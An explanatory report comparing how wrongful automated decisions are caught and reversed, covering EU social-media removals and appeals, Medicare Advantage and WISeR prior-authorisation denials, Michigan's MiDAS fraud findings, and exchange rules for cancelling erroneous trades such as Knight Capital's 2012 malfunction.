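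The Act does not require platforms to give a statement of reasons when they remove deceptive bulk advertising. A user whose post the software mistakes for spam may therefore get no explanation, and spam accounted for 46% of Facebook's removals.

Article 20 bars platforms from deciding complaints by software alone, but it doesn't set a minimum time for human review. On Facebook and Instagram, the median complaint from users whose posts or accounts Meta had restricted took 0.9 hours. That is fast enough to restore the teacher's announcement in time, if the reviewer has the information to judge it.

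EUbusiness reports the Commission's preliminary view that neither of Meta's two platforms appeared to let users add explanations or evidence to an appeal. If so, the teacher could not have told the reviewer what her talk was about unless she had already said so in the caption. The Irish Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to police illegal content online* (2025) describes another preliminary finding from October 2025, that the two platforms lacked an easy way to report illegal material.

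### How many posts and accounts come back

Platforms publish enough to calculate some of the rates, but not for the same things or the same periods. A dash marks a figure that the source for that row doesn't give:

| Type of action in the EU, and period | Total | By software | Appealed | Restored, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook posts removed, January to June 2025 | 23.8 million | 81% | 9.5% | 35% |
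| Facebook accounts closed, same period | 108.7 million | 97% | 3.5% | 23% |
| Facebook Marketplace listings removed, same period | 10.1 million | 52% | 1.4% | 8% |
| Facebook and Instagram ads and commercial content removed, same period | 10.7 million | 81% | 8.9% | 23% |
| TikTok posts removed, July to December 2025 | About 112 million | 94% | – | – |
| Tumblr users' appeals, July to December 2025 | – | – | 8,288 appeals | 42% |

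The first four rows use Meta's totals, the TikTok row comes from Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, and the Tumblr row comes from its owner, Automattic. Meta's appeals may concern removals from an earlier period, so its percentages are approximate. According to Shopifreaks (2026), the company has cut its EU moderation staff from about 7,700 to 5,900 since March 2026 as it shifts the work to AI, so current rates may differ.

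A low appeal rate doesn't mean users accept the decisions. Nearly all the closed Facebook accounts fell under "account integrity", a category that probably includes many fake accounts with no real owner to appeal. Users appealed 37% of Meta's account closures for fraud and deception, and 36% of those appeals succeeded.

Meta's European report doesn't count posts restored without an appeal. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* explains that the company also restores posts when it finds a problem itself. Meta's "automation overturn rate" includes both kinds of restoration, and was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. Meta restored 3.3% of Facebook's removed posts on appeal. The 0.8-point difference doesn't measure how many posts Meta restored without an appeal, because the 3.3% excludes Instagram.

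One rate can't be subtracted from the other because they cover different material. Meta also publishes the overturn rate for Facebook posts in each of the EU's 24 official languages, and it ranges from 5.9% for Slovenian to 24.7% for Maltese. An average can't be lower than all of its parts, so the 4.1% rate must include a lot of other material.

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found similar problems at eight large platforms in the first reports to use the Commission's common template. TikTok reported taking 258.7 million actions on its own initiative to enforce its rules, but the Commission's public database contained only 169.2 million. Neither number matches the 112 million removals, presumably because TikTok also counts lesser restrictions as actions.

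The share of successful appeals depends on how appeals are counted. Tumblr granted 42% of its appeals, but 10% of those appeals were duplicates, and excluding them raises the rate to 47%. Across all platforms, the Commission counted almost 50 million reversals in two years, or 30% of the 165 million appealed decisions.

### The mistakes that nobody contested

Meta estimates how many removals are wrong by having people check a sample. It multiplies the error rate for each type of violation by the number of removals of that type, as Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains. Suppose a platform removes 10 million posts as spam, 2% of them wrongly, and 1 million posts as bullying, 20% of them wrongly. It has made 200,000 mistakes of each kind. Applying the spam error rate to the bullying removals would count only 20,000 of the bullying mistakes.

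Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates from such samples that about one in ten removals worldwide was a mistake. According to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, Meta counted more than 36.5 million wrongly removed items on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram.

If 10% of Facebook's 23.8 million removals in the EU were also wrong, that would be about 2.4 million mistakes. Appeals restored 786,000 posts. Even if every restoration corrected a mistake, about 1.6 million wrong removals would have stood unless Meta found them itself.

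In the formula for the share reversed, the shares of mistakes noticed, mistakes contested and appeals granted would then multiply to about 33%, but Meta's figures don't give each share separately. If a third of the users affected by mistakes appealed and all of them won, Meta should make appeals easier to find and use. If half appealed and only two-thirds of those won, it also needs better reviewers. The 35% success rate can't distinguish between these cases, because it includes appeals from people whose posts did break the rules.

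Users also appeal some decisions much more often than others. They appealed 23% of Facebook's removals for bullying and harassment but under 4% of those for spam. Appeals succeeded in 17% of bullying cases and 55% of adult nudity cases, so the overall success rate also depends on the mix of removals.

The 10% estimate has its own weaknesses. It is a global figure for a later quarter, and Meta acknowledges that its labellers make mistakes and that the measure doesn't yet cover every kind of removal. But unlike the appeal figures, it doesn't depend on anyone filing an appeal. By mid-2026, Meta estimated that 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct.

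### Missing context, bad matches and stolen accounts

Software often misses the context that makes a post acceptable. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes how Facebook removed a Czech photographer's artistic nude, although the picture's blurred nipples complied with Meta's rules. The photographer took the case to the Centre, an outside dispute body, which recommended restoring the photo for adults only, and Meta did so.

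If someone wrongly adds a news photograph to a list of banned images, the platform's software removes every copy it recognises. Correcting the list stops new removals, but the platform must also find and restore the posts it has already removed. Otherwise, only people who appeal will get theirs back. Meta rechecks an entry when appeals against the removals it causes look abnormal, so this check also depends partly on users appealing.

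Some categories have high reversal rates. Facebook restored 38,730 posts it had removed for cybersecurity reasons, compared with 41,393 complaints, a ratio of about 94%. A list of dangerous links that mistakenly included safe ones could explain this, but Meta's report doesn't give the cause.

An account can also be banned for something its owner didn't do. Suppose an intruder takes over a baker's account and posts a fake investment offer. The post breaks the rules, so a reviewer who looks only at the post will uphold the ban. To correct the mistake, the reviewer needs login records that show who was using the account. Appeals Centre Europe doesn't accept disputes about hacked accounts.

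### The account bans of 2025

In 2025, more than 500 people contacted the BBC to complain that Meta had banned their Instagram or Facebook accounts and that they couldn't appeal or speak to anyone, according to MyJoyOnline. In July that year, the BBC reported that Meta had wrongly accused three users of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation and had reinstated them after journalists raised their cases with the company's press office.

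Appeals Centre Europe began accepting disputes about account suspensions in June 2025. By March 2026, it had received more than 14,000, of which over 5,000 were eligible. More than 4,600 of the eligible cases concerned Facebook or Instagram, but Meta supplied the relevant content in fewer than 100. In some cases, platforms told the centre they couldn't find the content.

When a platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, the centre may rule in the user's favour by default. The platform is free to ignore this ruling, so it can't restore the account. It also doesn't establish that the ban was wrong. The centre could examine fewer than 150 suspension cases, and it overturned the suspension in 35% of them.

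Default decisions also distort the centre's overall results. Across all types of dispute, the centre overturned 59% of the platforms' decisions in the 2,907 cases where it examined the content. Including the 7,378 default decisions, where nobody had reviewed the content, would raise the rate to 88%.

The users in the BBC's three cases probably could not have used the centre, because it doesn't accept disputes about child sexual abuse material. Meta restored 861,537 Facebook accounts in the EU after appeals in the first half of 2025, but that total doesn't separate bans like those the BBC described from others. Meta announced in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that its Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews its decisions, would for the first time examine how Meta disables accounts.

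Portugal's communications regulator received 98 complaints about digital services in the first quarter of 2026, three times as many as a year earlier, and half concerned Meta's platforms, according to The Portugal Post's *Instagram and Facebook Account Suspensions Spark Surge in Portugal Digital Complaints* (2026).

### What a restored post has lost

If the history teacher's post comes back on Friday, the restoration is technically complete, but people who would have seen the post in time may have missed the Thursday talk it advertised. The Czech photographer submitted a dispute in December 2025 and got the photo back in March 2026. Appeals Centre Europe took an average of 65 days to reach a decision.

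A platform could partly compensate users by showing a restored post to followers as if it were new. This would help the photographer much more than the teacher. A shop that lost its account for two months might get all its followers back and still have lost its Christmas orders.

Creators can lose income even when their posts stay online. In the first half of 2025, Facebook's software restricted earnings on 893,650 items in the EU. Users contested 6% of these restrictions, and Meta lifted 36% of those contested. Lifting a restriction lets a video earn money again, but most of its audience may already have watched it.

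Article 54 of the Act lets users seek compensation for losses that a platform causes by breaching its duties, but a wrong removal isn't necessarily a breach. If the platform explained its decision, handled the appeal properly and restored the post, the teacher might have no claim under this article.

### Harmful posts that stay up

People who report a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. Facebook received 1.94 million such complaints about posts in the first half of 2025 and removed about 190,000 posts as a result. About 10% of these complaints succeeded, compared with 35% of appeals against removals.

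Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with 63% of decisions to leave a post up, compared with 52% of decisions to remove one. For posts reported as hate speech, the rate was 70%. These rates don't apply to posts in general, because many disputes came from campaign groups that look for rule-breaking posts. But platforms still left up many posts that the Centre thought should be removed under the platforms' own rules.

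Language may be part of the reason. The Slovak group digiQ asked the centre to review posts that attacked Roma people, migrants and religious minorities, among others. Nearly all the posts were in Slovak, and the centre found that they had either escaped automated filters or gone unassessed. It overturned 84% of the platforms' decisions in the digiQ cases it reviewed.

Platforms often don't act on dispute decisions that go against them. After a Liverpool–Galatasaray football match in March 2026, another group reported hundreds of racist posts on Instagram. By the time the centre published its report, it had reviewed 20 of them and recommended removing all 20, but several were still online. Of more than 1,000 decisions in cases from digiQ and two other groups, the centre knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out. Article 24 requires platforms to publish the share of such decisions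 they implement, but the centre says it still doesn't receive consistent data.

Platforms must also publish indicators of their software's accuracy, including recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that it catches. Trujillo and colleagues list recall of 52% for Facebook and 73% for Instagram. YouTube reported 99.96% for ads but only 0.15% for users' posts. The gap is so large that it probably reflects different definitions. TikTok's recall, 93.8%, equals the share of its removals that Mobile Marketing Reads describes as automated, although the two figures should measure different things.

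A reviewer can also wrongly restore a harmful post on appeal. If a scammer wins an appeal against the removal of a fake investment offer, the platform counts the appeal as successful and people can see the scam again. Meta's restoration totals combine such cases with corrections of real mistakes.

Reducing wrongful removals can leave more harmful posts up. In January 2025, Meta announced steps to allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. By the third quarter, violent and graphic material and adult nudity had become more common on Facebook and Instagram, as had bullying on Facebook. Meta attributes these increases largely to changes in how its reviewers label samples. To determine how much of the increase was real, an outside auditor would have to relabel samples from before and after January by the same standard.

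## Insurance denials and fraud findings overturned

Insurers and benefit agencies also use software to help decide cases, and a wrong decision can leave someone without medical treatment or a month's pay. Private US health plans generally reconsider a denial only when the patient or doctor challenges it. Michigan, by contrast, re-examined tens of thousands of unappealed fraud findings that its unemployment system had issued between 2013 and 2015.

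### Four million denials in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. In 2024, 33 million people belonged to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. Nearly all members need the insurer's advance permission, called prior authorisation, for some services, such as chemotherapy or nursing facility stays.

Insurers report these decisions to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare. The health policy research organisation KFF analysed them, and KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) gives the rates from which these totals follow:

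| Stage, 2024 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 52.8 million | – |
| Denied in full or in part | 4.1 million | 7.7% of requests |
| Appealed to the insurer | About 470,000 | 11.5% of denials |
| Overturned in full or in part | About 380,000 | 80.7% of appeals, or 9.3% of denials |

Patients and doctors won four appeals out of five, yet insurers reversed fewer than one denial in ten. About 3.7 million denials stood.

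The data don't separate decisions made with AI from the rest, so the 80.7% doesn't measure AI's accuracy. Insurers report totals for each contract with CMS, without a breakdown by type of service. A bill in Congress would require insurers to tell the federal health department how many requests they approved or denied using AI, and the department would publish the figures, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026).

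Denial rates can also mislead. UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests and Elevance 4.2%, but UnitedHealth received one request per member and Elevance received three. Both therefore denied about 13 requests for every 100 members.

For 2025, insurers had to post some rates on their own websites. KFF found that Medicare Advantage plans overturned 67% of appealed denials. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier 80.7% because it covers only six large insurers and non-urgent requests. KFF also weighted it by membership, since insurers didn't have to publish the number of appeals.

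Among large insurers, KFF found lower overturn rates in Medicaid plans for people on low incomes (47%) and in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace (43%). One possible reason is that when a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. The health department's inspector general has suggested that this encourages plans to review the first appeal more carefully.

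### Why the error rate could be 9% or 98%

In 2024, appeals overturned 9.3% of all denials and upheld 2.2%. Nobody re-examined the other 88.5%. If every appeal decision was right, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9.3%, if all the unexamined denials were correct, to 97.8%, if they were all mistakes.

Applying the 80.7% to all denials assumes that the appealed ones were typical, but people choose which denials to appeal. A clinic with ten denied requests and time for two appeals will probably pick the two with the best evidence. It may win both, even if the insurer was right about the other eight.

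The denials that are appealed may also be weaker than those that are not, because a patient with a strong case may be too ill to appeal or may accept a cheaper treatment that is available sooner. In 2024, Kaiser had both the lowest appeal rate (1.6% of denials) and the lowest overturn rate (51% of appeals). If doctors simply appealed their best cases first, the insurer with the lowest appeal rate should have the highest overturn rate. However, Kaiser is unusual in that it generally operates its own hospitals, so its doctors may settle many disagreements before anyone files a request.

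Some appeals may succeed because they include documents missing from the original request. For example, a doctor requests a knee operation without attaching the scan, the insurer denies it, and the doctor appeals with the scan and gets approval. This counts as an overturned denial, although the insurer may have been right to refuse the first request. KFF raises this possibility and notes that the patient may wait longer either way. If this happens often, even the 9.3% overstates the insurers' errors.

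### The lawsuit over nH Predict

In 2023, the families of two deceased Medicare Advantage members sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool developed by its subsidiary naviHealth. They allege that the companies used an AI program to deny coverage in violation of members' insurance agreements (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). They also claim that the tool overrode physicians' decisions (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*).

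Optum, UnitedHealth's health services business, rejects this. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, an Optum spokesperson says the tool only helps staff, families and care providers understand what care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow CMS criteria and the member's plan.

Both accounts could be true. Suppose a tool estimates how many days each patient needs in a nursing facility, and employees who are free to disagree almost always end coverage on the estimated day. The estimate then determines nearly every outcome, even though employees make the decisions. To settle the question, the court would need to know how often staff departed from the estimate and what happened when they did.

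So far, the court has ruled only on how the case may proceed. In February 2025, it let some of the claims go ahead, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. In March 2026, it ordered UnitedHealth to hand over at least some of the documents in six of seven disputed categories. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) then gave the plaintiffs until September 14 to submit expert evidence for a class action, which would cover other members.

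In August, the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally bars lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. The defence matters because the plaintiffs want to recover, among other things, what they say members overpaid for insurance, according to the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). The court's *Scheduling Order* (2025) allowed work with trial experts to continue until April 2027, but that date may have changed since.

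### How WISeR handles a refusal

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals directly, has rarely required prior authorisation. In January 2026, CMS began testing wider use of it in six states through the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. In each state, one technology company reviews requests for more than a dozen services, including steroid injections in the spine and implanted nerve stimulators.

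CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) describes several ways to correct a refusal:

| Stage | Rule |
|---|---|
| First decision | The company normally answers within three days, or two if a delay could endanger the patient |
| Before a refusal | A clinician must review the request and confirm that it fails Medicare's criteria |
| Resubmission | The doctor may add documents and try again, as often as necessary |
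| Discussion between clinicians | The doctor can ask to speak to a reviewer with expertise in the condition |
| Formal appeal | The doctor provides the service without approval, bills Medicare, and can appeal once Medicare denies the claim |

A formal appeal requires someone to risk having to pay for the treatment first. Most doctors will probably resubmit instead, so an overturn rate based only on formal appeals would miss many corrections.

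In Texas, requests flagged by the contractor Cohere Health's AI system go to a clinician, according to the Texas Medical Association (TMA). This review catches a wrong refusal only if the clinician examines the request independently. The digital-rights group EFF (2026), which sued CMS for records about the pilot, cites research showing that AI recommendations often influence the people who review them.

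The companies also earn money from refusals. For each one that qualifies, CMS pays a share of what Medicare would typically have spent:

**payment = typical cost × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier**

The discount removes savings that Medicare's existing reviews would have made anyway, and the multiplier ranges from 90% to 100% depending on quality scores. For a $4,000 procedure with a 10% discount, a company would earn $900 with the top quality scores and $810 with the worst.

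The company loses this money if it approves a resubmission within 120 days or if a claims appeal succeeds, so it has a reason to avoid refusals that a doctor is likely to contest. But if the doctor gives up, the company keeps its $900 whether or not the refusal was right.

CMS also lets doctors skip the reviews for at least a year if they have submitted ten or more requests and the company approved at least 90% of them. This spares reliable doctors the paperwork, but it will make approval rates harder to compare over time. Once these doctors' requests are no longer counted, the overall approval rate can fall even if the companies judge requests as before.

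### WISeR's first months

In June 2026, the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) was still asking CMS for basic figures from each state, including approvals and appeals. The available results come mostly from news reports and the records EFF obtained.

In Texas, about 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after a physician's review, according to Washington Post figures cited in the Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026). If both rates cover the same requests, the physician's review led to approval for 58% of those not approved at first (22 of every 38). This could mean that the first step was often wrong, or that it sensibly referred uncertain requests to a physician.

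Two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix, the contractor for Washington State, refused more requests than it approved. In Ohio, Innovaccer told CMS before the launch that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready, so a high approval rate there in the early months would not be evidence that the software made good decisions.

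Some doctors couldn't correct a refusal because they hadn't received a complete decision letter. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes warning letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies. In New Jersey, 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days. The Arizona contractor, Zyter, had sent no decision letters by late February, and doctors in Washington complained of blank or incomplete ones. Without the reason for a refusal, a doctor can only guess which document to add. Zyter told CMS that its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review.

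A survey of 16 hospitals in Washington found that patients were waiting four to eight weeks for approval of procedures they used to have within about two weeks. Sen. Cantwell's office published the results in its *Snapshot Report*, which is openly hostile to the pilot.

WISeR also appears to have reduced the care patients receive. Neprash and Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country over the pilot's first six months. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other targeted services by 19.5%, relative to earlier levels. Neprash cautions that nobody can yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Some doctors may have stopped offering these treatments to avoid the paperwork, in which case there is no denial to appeal.

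The pilot may not last. In July, the Senate rejected a repeal attempt by 50 votes to 46, but the temporary spending law that leaves the pilot running expires on December 11, 2026.

### Fraud findings without an investigator

Michigan's case involved much older technology. In October 2013, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) on new claims. MiDAS applied fixed rules to find signs of fraud and could issue a fraud finding and penalty without an employee examining the case. The agency stopped these automatic decisions in August 2015, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

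People could appeal, but it was expensive. Michigan Public (2015) reports that a man named Patterson hired a lawyer with $2,000 he had set aside for his taxes. The judge ruled in his favour because there was no evidence that he had committed fraud. Someone without $2,000 might have had to face the hearing alone or let the finding stand.

The agency re-examined its findings in stages and withdrew 20,965 (93%) of the first 22,427 it checked, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). This first review covered fewer than half of the 53,633 cases then known, but press coverage, including InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*, often gives 93% as the error rate of MiDAS.

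The remaining cases were different. A computer had flagged them too, but employees had later worked on them and contacted the claimant, according to the agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). The agency's interim result for these cases is in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), and WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reports the overall outcome it announced that August:

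| Stage of the review | Cases | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First cases | 22,427 | 93% |
| Cases with staff involvement, by May 2017 | Part of about 28,000 | 47.5% |
| Completed review, August 2017 | More than 62,000 | About 44,000, or 70% |

A later article, Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017), counts 62,784 cases but says the agency reversed 85% of them. The 70% and 85% rates would be consistent if the 85% applied only to cases that MiDAS decided alone. With 47.5% of the other cases reversed, an overall rate of 70% would then mean that MiDAS decided about 60% of all cases alone. The article doesn't make this distinction, so the 70%, which matches the agency's own count of reversals, is the safer figure.

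The agency also reversed almost half of the cases that involved staff, so staff involvement didn't prevent wrong findings. Employees may have corrected some of the computer's mistakes, or they may have received a different sort of case.

### The people who had not appealed

According to WKAR, the completed review covered people who had received a fraud penalty and not appealed. If Michigan had corrected only the findings that people contested, as the Medicare Advantage plans do, all 44,000 findings would have remained in place.

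As with Facebook's removed posts, decisions that nobody appealed could still be wrong. Insurance requests and fraud accusations involve different rules and evidence, so we can't conclude that 70% of unappealed Medicare denials are wrong.

The agency was reviewing its own decisions, and Democrats in the state legislature complained of "little transparency". A reversed fraud finding doesn't prove that the person was entitled to every payment, since someone can be overpaid through an honest mistake.

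It may not have reached everyone, either. A lawyer for the state later disclosed in court that the agency had also used MiDAS to look for fraud in claims going back another six years. Jennifer Lord, a lawyer for the claimants, worried that some of the people who filed those claims might have no remedy, according to InsuranceNewsNet.

### What the refunds left unrepaired

In August 2017, the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to its announcement, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). That is about $470 per reversed case. The average is probably low because the state hadn't yet collected anything from many of the people it accused.

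The dispute continued after the refunds. Claimants had brought a class action, Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency, in 2015, accusing the state of wrongly seizing wages, tax refunds and other assets without due process. The State of Michigan's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022) describes the resulting agreement, which took seven years and two Michigan Supreme Court decisions to reach, so someone accused in 2013 could have waited nine years for a settlement.

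Deleting a fraud finding and refunding seized pay doesn't undo the harm people suffered while they were without the money. Gongwer, a Michigan political news service, reports that 1,100 of about 37,000 people wrongly found to have committed fraud filed for bankruptcy, though it cautions that some might have done so anyway. Lawyers said that clients had lost their homes and that their marriages had collapsed.

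### What a random sample would add

A full review identifies each person who is owed a correction, but it takes a lot of work. At half an hour per case, re-examining all 4.1 million Medicare Advantage denials from 2024 would take about two million hours, a year's work for more than 1,000 full-time reviewers. Reviewing a random sample of 1,000 denials would take 500 hours.

If reviewers found that 300 of the 1,000 sampled denials were wrong, the error rate for all denials would be about 30%, give or take three percentage points. The appeals show only that the rate is between 9.3% and 97.8%.

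Reviewers could also separate bad decisions from incomplete requests by judging each case twice, first with only the documents the insurer had and then with the full medical record. If 100 of the 300 overturned denials were wrong based on the original documents, the insurer needs better reviewers or software. For the other 200, someone needed to ask the patient's doctor for missing records, such as a scan.

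Reviewing a sample of denials corrects only the mistakes in that sample. But if most of the mistakes involved one service, such as nursing-home stays, the insurer could review every denial of that service. For WISeR, CMS already has a guide to auditing the companies' decisions, and EFF lists it among the documents. Publishing the audit results by state would give doctors and patients a better idea of the error rate than the appeals can.

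The checks would also have to happen quickly. In 2017, Michigan could still refund a pay cheque seized over a 2014 fraud finding, but a patient who needed three weeks of rehabilitation after a stroke would get little benefit from an approval three years later.

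## Erroneous automated trades cancelled by exchanges

The trading programs involved in the best-known stock market errors were conventional software following fixed instructions, not AI agents. They are a useful comparison because finance has had written rules for reversing automated actions for decades, including a US rule on cancelling mistaken trades that dates from 1990.

When an exchange cancels a trade, the buyer no longer owes the money, the seller no longer owes the shares, and the price disappears from the public record. This can harm the trader on the other side of the error, who usually did nothing wrong and may already have acted on the trade.

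### Knight Capital's missed server

Knight Capital was a brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, its software sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The fullest account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

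The fault was in a router that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight was adding code for a new New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) program for retail investors. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had previously activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, programmers moved the code that counted shares already traded to determine when Power Peg should stop, and nobody tested Power Peg afterwards.

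Knight began installing the new code on July 27, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. The staged release probably couldn't have exposed the mistake, because the NYSE program didn't start until August 1.

At 8:01 that morning, an internal system began sending staff emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

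After the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it could no longer detect when a customer's order was complete. The router turned 212 customer orders into four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others.

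### A rollback that spread the fault

Knight's staff looked for the cause while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made the problem worse. Suspecting the new code was reasonable, since the trouble had started on its first day of use.

Removing the new code from those seven servers made them read the flag the old way and start running Power Peg, as the eighth server was already doing. The old version had been safe for years only because no incoming order carried the flag. The rollback didn't change the orders, which customers had already marked for the new program. For the rollback to work, Knight would also have had to block those orders or clear their flags.

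Disconnecting the router would have stopped the erroneous orders whatever the cause, but Knight had no guidance on when to do that. The SEC's findings don't separate losses before the rollback from losses after it, so the rollback's cost is unknown.

Senior staff could see a large position building up in one internal account. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped orders once the account exceeded it, and the monitoring screen didn't show the limit. If the unwanted positions grew evenly, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at $2 million would have acted within about a second.

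### The trades that NYSE cancelled

The NYSE examined irregular trading in 140 stocks and cancelled trades in six, according to City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. NPR's *Sharp Swings in Stocks Renew Concerns About Computer Trading* (2012) quotes the exchange's notice, which covered trades between 9:30 and 10:15 at prices at least 30% above or below that day's opening price.

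One of the six was Wizzard Software, a tiny company whose shares had closed at $3.50 the day before and rose to $14.76. Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital trading malfunction spooks trading on New York Stock Exchange* gives the cut-off as $4.68, which implies an opening price of $3.60. Anyone who sold at $14 therefore had the sale cancelled, while a sale at $4.60, 28% above the opening price, stood.

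Exchanges let most of Knight's trades stand because their prices weren't far enough from normal. Knight lost about 7% of the combined value of its unwanted positions, a modest loss per share that ruined the firm because it had traded so many shares. A rule that cancels only trades at extreme prices reverses few trades like these.

The 30% threshold matches the rule for errors involving 20 or more stocks. For a mistake in a single low-priced stock, the usual threshold was 10%. Knight had to meet a stricter test because its error was larger, which looks perverse from the firm's side, but a larger error also affects more counterparties, who need to know quickly whether their trades will stand.

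### What the rule says now

In 2022, US exchanges sharply limited cancellations during regular hours, 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. The Texas Stock Exchange's *Clearly Erroneous Execution Rules* (2026) shows that the exchanges' rules still match each other. A mistaken trade normally stands if it falls inside the day's price bands, which are moving upper and lower limits on a stock's price.

An exchange can still review a regular-hours trade if the stock has no price bands, if the bands were unavailable or a technical fault let the trade through, or if it took place during an official halt. It can also review trades when the bands were calculated from a wrong price. A notice in the Federal Register (2022) gives the example of a company that combines every ten $5 shares into one worth $50. If trading opens at $5 by mistake, the software correctly calculates bands of $4.50 to $5.50 around the wrong price.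 An exchange officer can then use $50 as the reference price and cancel the $5 trades.

Under the New York Stock Exchange rule, only a member firm can request a review, so an ordinary investor has to go through a broker. The exchange must receive the request within 30 minutes of the trade. An officer of the exchange decides, generally within another 30 minutes and no later than the start of regular trading the next day. Officers can also open a review themselves.

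The losing firm has 30 minutes to appeal. The appeal goes to a panel of the exchange's chief regulatory officer, or a delegate, and representatives of two member firms with no connection to the parties. A firm that appeals and loses pays $500. Some rulings made jointly with other exchanges can't be appealed, because so many trades depend on them.

The officer compares the price with the last sale before the disputed trade:

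| Last sale, or size of the event | Regular hours, stocks without price bands | Early session |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| $25.01 to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Above $50 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 to 19 stocks within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more stocks within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

Suppose a stock last sold at $40, and at 8:10 a.m. a broker's program buys 500 shares at $46 because of a misplaced digit. The trade qualifies for cancellation because the price is above the threshold of $44, which is 10% over the last sale. The broker has until 8:40 to request a cancellation, and if the exchange's officer grants it, the broker avoids overpaying by $3,000. If the program had paid $43, the purchase would normally have stood and the mistake would have cost the broker $1,500.

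If the broker notices the error only at 8:45, it is probably too late to have the trade cancelled. An officer may accept a request up to an hour after the trade, but mainly when the price was off by more than three times the threshold, which here means a price above $52.

Shares also trade outside exchanges, for example directly between dealers. FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokers, applies the same thresholds to those trades under its rule *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*. If an exchange has cancelled similar trades, FINRA generally does the same, so that the two halves of a deal don't get different rulings.

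### The cancellations of May 6, 2010

Many of these details are a response to the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when US share prices fell by more than 9% from the previous day's close before rebounding, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments*. Shares in the brewer Boston Beer fell from $56 to one cent and recovered. Many automated orders executed as programmed but at prices nobody had expected, whereas Knight's errors were one firm's mistake.

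Late that day, the exchanges decided to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3 p.m. New York time at prices at least 60% above or below the last price at 2:40, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Clearly erroneous’ trades to be canceled after some stocks dive to pennies* (2010). For Boston Beer, the lower cut-off was about $22.40, so somebody who had sold at $23 didn't get the shares back.

The cut-off could also hurt people who had bought during the fall. Suppose a dealer buys 1,000 shares at $19 in a stock that was at $50 before the crash, and resells them minutes later at $25, making $6,000. The exchange then cancels every trade at $20 or below, which removes her purchase but leaves her sale. She now owes 1,000 shares she doesn't have, and the price is back at $50. Buying them costs her $50,000, but she received only $25,000 from the sale, so she loses $25,000.

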